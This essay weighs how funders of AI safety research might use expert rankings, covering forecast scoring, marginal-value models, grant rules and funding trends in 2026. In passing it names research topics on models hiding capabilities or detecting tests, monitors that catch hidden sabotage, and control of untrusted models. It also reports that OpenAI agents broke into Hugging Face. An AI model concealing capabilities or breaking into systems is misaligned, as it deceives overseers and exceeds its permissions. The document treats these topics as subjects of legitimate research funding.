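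AI systems could help a foundation rank research priorities quickly and cheaply, but they may also pull research towards the problems they can detect. *Open Problems in AI Evaluation*, from the International Programme on AI Evaluation (December 2026), addresses this risk. Researchers increasingly use AI to study how to evaluate AI, so a model's output influences which of its own weaknesses they look for. They may neglect problems that the model can't detect and give too much attention to those it identifies easily. The organizers call this "AI-mediated drift".

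In response, human experts drew up a list of 39 open problems from the top down. They adapted its seven categories from earlier work on how science in general performs, checks and rewards research, and deliberately ignored the usual divisions between safety, fairness and capabilities. The list includes models that conceal their capabilities or detect that they are being tested, unsafe sandboxes (the sealed environments where evaluators run models), and weak evaluation of groups of agents. "Competition between priorities" is also one of the 39. The organizers have opened an online platform where researchers can propose questions, assign priorities and record who is working on what. They also don't want the urgent needs of AI companies to be the main source of problems.

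Nobody knows how large the drift is, and measuring it is one of the platform's aims. The best related figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI tools advance faster in their careers, but AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%, as work moves towards areas with plenty of data. This contraction is small, and it concerns the use of AI as a tool, before anyone asked models what to study. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, describe how the contraction could grow. Models improve most in the areas that influential benchmarks cover, and scientists get the most help in those areas, so whoever picks the problems for a benchmark also steers science.

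In AI safety, AI help will probably favor work with quick, reliable scores, such as testing whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent. The *TasteVal* models beat the experts on this kind of work. Alignment theory mostly has no such score. It could become less tractable than measurable work for that reason alone, and an honest panel would then be right to rate it lower per dollar. But if AI systems make measurable work very cheap, that work will also need less of the foundation's money, and human researchers may be worth more on problems that are hard to score. A ranking can't settle this unless its organizers tell raters how much AI help to assume.

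AI can also distort a panel whose organizers never chose to use it. If 50 experts prepare their answers with the same chatbot, the panel may contain far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

### How fast a ranking ages

Readers can compare the specialists' ratings, from the winter of 2024–25, with what people in the field called urgent in 2026. In September of that year, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Flying blind into the AI age*. The same month, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading AI companies to host independent evaluators.

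| Topic | Place in the 2025 survey | Signs of urgency in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behavior in tests | 3rd | One of the 39 open problems; part of a critical priority in the Singapore Consensus |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4th | Part of the same Singapore priority |
| Evaluating groups of agents | 7th | One of the 39 open problems |
| Evaluation methodology | 14th | The appeal by Osborne and Barez |
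| Evaluating automated AI research | No rank, too few raters | Leading companies' safety frameworks track it, as Jaffe and Sherburn note |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Not on the list | The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum |

At first sight, the ranking seems to have held up. The topics that specialists rated highly are still prominent almost two years later, and the clearest omissions are topics they had no real chance to rank. The most serious omission is automated AI research, because a funder who assumed that unranked topics were not priorities would have missed one of the main concerns of 2026.

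This comparison is a very weak test of foresight, though, because Premise 5 is about results and the table contains no data on them. A topic that people still call urgent is one that research hasn't solved. If the money spent on detecting deception had worked very well, deception might have dropped off the lists by now, and the specialists' high rating would look like a mistake.

The people who wrote the 2026 lists also belong to much the same community as the 2025 raters, so agreement may only show that the community hasn't changed its mind. Three of the sources in the table are about evaluation, so it is unsurprising that they call for more work on it. Finally, the labels are broad and cover 105 sub-areas, so almost any concern from 2026 will match something near the top.

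How long a ranking stays useful probably depends on which part of it a funder relies on. Importance should change slowly, unless AI systems gain a new ability. Tractability can change within months, as new tools arrive or a method stops working on new models. The value of an additional dollar also changes whenever another funder starts funding the same area, even if nobody learns anything new.

For the foundation with $10 million, premise 5 is the weakest of the five. The case that agent oversight will deliver more than alignment theory still rests mainly on the specialists' opinion, although there is no particular reason to expect it to deliver less.

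### A forecast that could be scored

O'Brien and colleagues came close to asking for a forecast in their 2025 survey. Their tractability statement was about whether spending $10 million on a sub-area over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Those two years end between December 2026 and March 2027, but nobody will be able to score the answers, because no funder gave each sub-area the $10 million and the quoted phrase has no agreed meaning. However, O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each sub-area. A new survey could turn the best of those indicators into forecasting questions.

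A forecasting question can be scored only if it specifies an outcome, a date, a judge and a funding condition. For agent oversight, the question might be: "If funders spend at least $10 million more on this area in 2027 and 2028, will an independent tester find by June 2029 a monitor that catches 90% of hidden sabotage attempts and raises false alarms in no more than 1% of honest runs?" Each expert answers with a probability. To compare domains, the panel also needs an outcome that means the same thing in all of them, such as whether at least two leading AI companies will be using a result of the research in a product.

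The usual way to mark such answers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives 70% for agent oversight and 20% for alignment theory, and only the first comes true. The expert's score is (0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.065. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

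This still rewards experts for knowing what would have happened anyway. A funder wants to know what the money changes, so each expert should give one probability with the grant and another without it. If an expert says 70% with the grant and 60% without, the grant adds only 10 points, and a domain at 30% and 5% would be a better buy if the two outcomes are equally valuable. Organizers can test only one of the two probabilities in each domain. But if they choose at random which domains in a group receive the money, they can check both sets of forecasts across the group.

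Testing whether experts can predict which research will pay off would take a long time. A panel that picks the better of two domains 60% of the time needs about 100 independent comparisons for its record to be two standard errors better than chance. A list as long as the 2025 survey's yields 52 separate pairs, so the test would need two rounds, and at $10 million per domain each round would cost more than $1 billion. A realistic trial would use much smaller grants and start with quick outcomes, such as whether a new monitoring method beats the old one on a fixed test within a year.

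## How a ranking should guide funding

All five premises hold only in part, so the specialists' list is more reliable for broad differences between kinds of work than for exact ranks. Funders can still use such a list to decide where to look, but they need other information to set a budget.

### The advice that came with the survey

O'Brien and colleagues didn't tell funders to start at rank 1 and work down. They sorted their advice by the size of the budget and the time available:

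| Budget and period | What to fund | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million, up to two years | Independent dangerous-capability evaluations, scalable oversight tools, multi-agent testbeds | High promise, strong agreement, too little money for the size of the risk |
| Over $10 million, two to five years | Coordinated programs in AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security, such as supply-chain integrity and confidential computing | Critical, but not tractable on a small scale |
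| Supporting measures | Talent programs, subsidized access to advanced models, public statements by governments about which gaps matter | Shortage of skills and poor coordination |

The most useful step is to separate small budgets from large ones. Access control, which ranked 44th under an assumed budget of $10 million, may be a poor choice for a small foundation but a good one for a government. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments take on such topics because few others can pay for large, long programs.

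They also match each remedy to the cause of the gap. If a topic lacks money, a government can fund it directly. If funders don't know that the gap exists, a government can list the topic as an official priority, which costs very little. If trained people are scarce, scholarships and retraining help more than research grants. And if outside researchers can't study the most advanced models, governments could offer tax breaks to companies that submit their models to independent evaluation. A promise score doesn't show which of these shortages a domain has, so a funder should find out before awarding grants, because extra grants in a field with no spare researchers may mostly raise salaries.

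In the first row, O'Brien and colleagues probably use "scalable oversight" to mean tools for monitoring agents, which ranked fourth. In the survey, though, the term is a category of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge. None of the category's five sub-areas reached the top 15, and one is on the list of important but hard topics. A funder who took the phrase literally would pay for work that the raters scored lower.

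It is also unclear whether the first row's budget of less than $10 million is for each sub-area or for all the sub-areas it covers. Raters judged what $10 million would do for each sub-area, and the work in the first row covers at least seven. If those sub-areas share the budget, each would get less than $1.5 million on average, and raters were not asked what that amount would achieve.

### Why an extra dollar may belong further down the list

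The first money in a domain usually pays for the best projects, and later money goes to weaker ones. A simple model of this sets a domain's value at w × ln(F), where F is its total funding in millions of dollars, ln is the natural logarithm, and w is a weight for how much the domain matters. Each doubling of funding then adds the same amount of value, and an extra million is worth about w ÷ F.

Suppose a funder has a new $10 million to divide between two domains:

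| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (w) | 20 | 13 |
| Current funding | $50 million | $5 million |
| Value of an extra million now | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| Gain if the domain gets all $10 million | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Value of an extra million after that | 0.33 | 0.87 |

An extra million does 6.5 times as much good in B as in A, even though A ranks first by weight. Even after B has received the whole $10 million, another million there would add 0.87 units, more than twice as much as in A, so all the new money should go to B. Dividing it equally would gain 10.9 units, and dividing it in proportion to the weights would gain 9.8. A should get nothing until B's funding reaches $32.5 million.

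The weights are close to the promise scores of agent oversight (19.70) and verifiable architectures (13.06). The funding figures are invented, but if they were right and the scores were weights, the foundation with $10 million should fund alignment theory instead of agent oversight.

The promise scores aren't weights, though. If the raters took "additional" money literally, the scores already reflect current funding, and dividing by it would count neglectedness twice. If accurate raters expect the next $10 million to avert 6 units of harm in a domain that has $50 million, and 3 units in a domain that has $5 million, the first domain is the better choice. Dividing those estimates by current funding gives 0.12 and 0.60, which wrongly favors the second.

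Nobody can tell how the 2025 raters read the statement, but a future survey could avoid this ambiguity. It could tell raters how much funding each domain already receives and ask about extra money, or it could ask how much each domain matters as a whole and let the organizers decide how to divide the money.

The example also assumes that A matters only about one and a half times as much as B, which five-point ratings can't establish. But the funder doesn't need an exact ratio. B has a tenth of A's funding, so the first dollar should go to B unless A matters more than ten times as much. Whether it does is debatable, but that is much easier to judge than whether a score should be 19 or 20.

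Current funding is at least partly public. Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants from public sources, but public grants don't include what AI companies spend on their own research. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the foundation Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do real-world tasks, two and a half times the sum their raters were asked to imagine.

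The logarithm fails for very small sums because it makes the first dollar in an empty domain infinitely valuable, which is false for something like secure chip design. Suppose a chip program would be worth 60 units with $40 million and nothing with less. A foundation with $10 million should not fund it unless others will supply the rest. A funder with $40 million should, because splitting that sum between A and B would gain at most 29 units. This is a good reason to give separate advice on larger budgets, as O'Brien and colleagues do.

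Rank matters more as budgets grow. A funder with a new $1 billion would need only a small part of the money to fill B's gap, and the best division of the full sum would be about $589 million for A and $411 million for B, close to the ratio of the weights. The small foundation mostly needs to know which domains others have neglected, while a very large one needs to know how much each domain matters.

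### Rival rules for choosing

Funders could also choose in other ways, and these would send the foundation's $10 million to quite different places.

**Funding the top-ranked domain** is cheap, open to inspection and hard for lobbyists to influence. The funder needs no staff who know the field, and the record of medical grant panels suggests that expert scores contain some information about results. But the rule works badly when every funder follows the same list. If five foundations with $10 million each all gave to domain A, they would gain a total of 13.9 units, while the best division of their $50 million would gain 32.3. They would also have to agree on which domain ranks first. The published survey puts the forecasting of new capabilities first, but a simple correction for small samples puts agent oversight there.

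A funder that spreads its money across ten domains won't lose everything if a shock hits one whole domain, and it will learn something about all ten before the next round. This is a strong argument for spreading money when the funder is a government that provides much of a field's funding. It is weaker for a small foundation, because society's protection depends on how the whole field's money is spread. If other funders already pay for evaluations, a foundation improves that spread most by putting all its money into something they have left out. Ten grants of $1 million may also be too small to support a good team in any domain.

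The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grant-maker, holds a portfolio for another reason. *Our grantmaking process* describes "hits-based giving", which means funding work that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. One example is a niche policy proposal that officials may ignore but that could influence national governments. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, which backs many startups in the hope that a few will pay for the rest.

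If a few successes produce most of the value, average scores are a poor way to find them, and there is a case for funding proposals that only one expert loves. For example, five reviewers might all expect proposal X to avert 3 units of harm, while four of them expect nothing from proposal Y and the fifth expects 30 units. Y's average estimate is 6 units, twice X's. But on a five-point scale, X might get five 4s and average 4, while Y gets one 5 and four 1s and averages 1.8. Some science funders, such as Denmark's Villum Foundation, have given reviewers a "golden ticket" that lets one person get a proposal like Y funded.

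In the 2025 survey, this rule would favor verifiable architectures, the topic that divided raters most. The enthusiastic reviewer may be mistaken, however. Among a hundred proposals, the one with the most extreme praise probably received some of it through error or friendship, and the four reviewers who expected nothing may have spotted a fatal flaw. A funder can limit such mistakes by giving each reviewer very few tickets and requiring them to answer the others' objections in writing.

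Funders should leave the choice of projects to a grantmaker who has their own view of what matters most. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which the grantmaker doesn't wait for proposals. They might pick a sub-problem, write a plan for a new organization to work on it, and pitch the plan to possible founders. This requires such a view. They can also fund projects that need each other, like an interpretability method and the evaluation that would use it. Scoring each project separately doesn't capture that dependence.

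A grantmaker with a firm theory can choose priorities far from the survey's. *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* starts from the belief that, with alignment theory at anything like its present level, AI far beyond human ability would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if its goals were wrong. It therefore calls for technical work ambitious enough to apply to such systems. On that view, the foundation might well fund alignment theory.

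If the theory is wrong, all the grants may fail together. Applicants will also learn which beliefs to express. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform from the organization that runs the LessWrong forum, reduces the risk of grants failing together by using several evaluators. Donors can defer to evaluators with strong track records, share the cost of a project with other donors, and keep control of their own money. But a strong record is hard to define when nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

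A funder could reject the weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery, since reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ordering good ones. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this with one of its grant schemes since 2013. A lottery saves time and leaves little room for favoritism. It also creates a fair comparison between funded and unfunded projects, which studies of grant panels almost always lack.

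A lottery ignores what reviewers know about the best proposals. That could be a real loss, because the medical panels' scores were especially good at predicting the rare great successes. A lottery also requires more good proposals than the funder can afford. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready to start. It would also be odd to draw lots between agent oversight and the mathematics of training errors when specialists rated one clearly above the other.

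The foundation can combine these rules. It could use the ranking only to exclude domains that scored low with little disagreement, which would keep verifiable architectures eligible. It could then look up how much money the remaining domains receive, and let a grantmaker who knows the people choose among proposals in the least funded ones. With little downside, it could also reserve $1 million for a project that one adviser loves and draw lots whenever two proposals seem equally good.

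### How funders set priorities now

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation renamed Coefficient Giving late that year, published a *Request for Proposals* that listed 21 areas of technical research. The foundation planned to spend about $40 million on them in five months. Staff consulted technical advisers to draw up the list, marked eight areas as favorites and set a high bar for three others. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

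Open Philanthropy was frank about how it chose. It warned that the list was biased toward areas its own evaluators knew, that it was not a list of the objectively most important ones, and that the priorities would probably change. Several of the 21 areas have a rough counterpart in the 2025 survey:

| Area in the call | Status in the call | Nearest survey sub-area | Survey rank |
|---|---|---|---|
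| Practical uses of methods that look inside a model | Favorite | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 |
| Testing systems that constrain and monitor AI | Favorite | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | Favorite | Adversarial training for alignment | 42 |
| Testing whether models can hide dangerous behavior | Ordinary | Latent capabilities | 6 |
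| Finding what features a model represents | Ordinary | Feature and circuit analysis | 60 |
| Robust unlearning | Ordinary | Targeted changes to a model's behavior | 67 |

Both lists give using interpretability methods higher priority than searching for new features. They differ on other topics. Biological and cyber evaluations are near the top of the survey but missing from the call. Their absence is weak evidence about the foundation's priorities, because the foundation had a separate call for capability evaluations.

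In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million from the institute and its partners. It invites proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, as well as interpretability and AI control. The government is therefore funding theoretical work of a kind that the 2025 raters mostly ranked low.

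Two calls from 2026 were narrower. One of them, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants had to show how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe, for instance by verifying agreements as neutral parties. The call had the same budget as the imaginary foundation and was for governance work, which the 2025 survey had excluded.

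Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, including ways to improve a model's ability to defend computer systems more than its ability to attack them. This topic suits the company's business, since it publishes open-weight models itself, but the topic is also one of the Singapore Consensus's three critical priorities. Thinking Machines deliberately left its list of research directions incomplete so that people with other ideas would still apply.

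None of these funders is known to have used an expert ranking. Open Philanthropy could not have used the published 2025 survey in its call, because applications closed on April 15, a month before the survey came out. In the survey, O'Brien and colleagues cite that call as evidence of where money was going. At least one smaller AI safety fund has since cited the survey in a discussion of funding gaps, but that doesn't mean it chose grants by rank.

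Funders such as Open Philanthropy already use expert advisers, but outsiders can't see which advisers disagreed or how strongly. A ranking with published scores would be most useful to a foundation before it writes its call for proposals, when it has no proposals to read. The call then affects what researchers propose. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants who were considering several topics to choose one it had marked as a favorite and avoid the three it had marked as having a high bar, so its marks probably changed the pool of proposals before anyone reviewed one.

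### The dispute over ambition

One of those three topics was "new moonshots", entirely new approaches to controlling AI much smarter than people. In the same call, Open Philanthropy argued that many current safety techniques would probably fail for such systems and that replacing them seemed to require fundamental research. The foundation may have expected most moonshot proposals to be bad, but a researcher with an unusual idea would have found the high bar discouraging.

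In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun (2026) wished that the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and thought that jobs and funding were biased against doing so. He thanked people whose risky projects had failed, even if the failure had seemed obvious to others from the start, as long as the work wasn't likely to do harm. He had planned to name such projects, but felt uncomfortable deciding whom to include without a more thorough analysis.

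Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, replied to Braun that he found the claim hard to judge without examples, and he gave two. He was glad that people had pursued the work of ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of neural networks. But he thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a network, had probably been bad for the field. It had occupied people who could have done something else, and he believed that its apparent ambition had made the research worse. He would have preferred that researchers turn to practical uses earlier, or make more careful claims about progress toward their ambitious goal.

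Shlegeris's second example is a problem for both him and Braun. If funding and jobs always worked against ambition, so many people probably wouldn't have joined such an ambitious program. But its popularity also made it a fairly safe career choice. The incentives may work against unfashionable ideas, whether or not they are ambitious. Each man also has some stake in the argument, since Braun works on interpretability and Shlegeris's organization, Redwood, specializes in AI control, which competes for the same researchers. The 2025 raters were just as divided over feature and circuit analysis.

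A ranking like the 2025 one would add to the pressure that Braun describes. An honest rater would give a low tractability score to a project with a 5% chance of solving a central problem of alignment, even if the project were well worth funding. A funder that follows promise scores will tend to reject long shots, even if it never chose to avoid them.

Some funders now explicitly ask for ambition. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched by September 2026, calls for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives on critical problems "that no one owns". This is a different kind of ambition from Braun's. A founder can build a large organization around a neglected problem using well-tested methods, while an idea that will almost certainly fail may need only one person to pursue it.

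Neither side has offered much data. To test Braun's claim, funders could publish how many high-risk proposals they received, what share they accepted compared with safer ones, and how both groups turned out. They could do this without naming anyone, which would avoid the discomfort that stopped Braun's list.

### Money and staff in late 2026

Favaloro's account of Open Philanthropy suggests that money was not the main constraint even before 2026. He wrote that a shortage of grantmakers, due partly to difficulty hiring people with the technical knowledge, had limited the foundation's technical safety funding. If budgets grow faster than staff, each grantmaker has to make larger grants or check them less carefully. Following a ranking then looks attractive because it takes little time, but it can't make up for a shortage of projects to fund.

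Budgets may grow a great deal. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he said is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, since the $40 billion covers philanthropy of every kind.

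The main effect on a ranking is that its funding data will go out of date quickly. A domain with $5 million this year could have $50 million next year, and a foundation that chose it because it was neglected would find it crowded. Funders could reduce this risk by telling one another what they plan to support before they announce it.

The money could also disappear. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the chance of a crash, such as an 80% fall in the leading AI companies' value or revenue within two years. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote the questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that safety funding is heavily exposed because much of it comes from AI company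 staff and the OpenAI Foundation, and other major donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, may also have large stakes in AI.

Chen raises the possibility that a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival company's system, in which case AI could keep improving while donors who had relied on Anthropic shares lost their money. A commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That is plausible if the crash happens because AI disappoints. The security programs that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would be especially vulnerable because they last two to five years. A funder can protect such a program by setting aside the full sum at the start, in something other than AI shares.

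Which domains need outside help may also depend on where existing funding comes from. Redwood Research was one of the groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can have an incentive to meet regulatory standards by understating what their models can do. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares may feel some of the same pressure. If the foundation's $10 million comes from elsewhere, it has a further reason to pay for independent tests of latent capabilities, and no promise score includes that reason.
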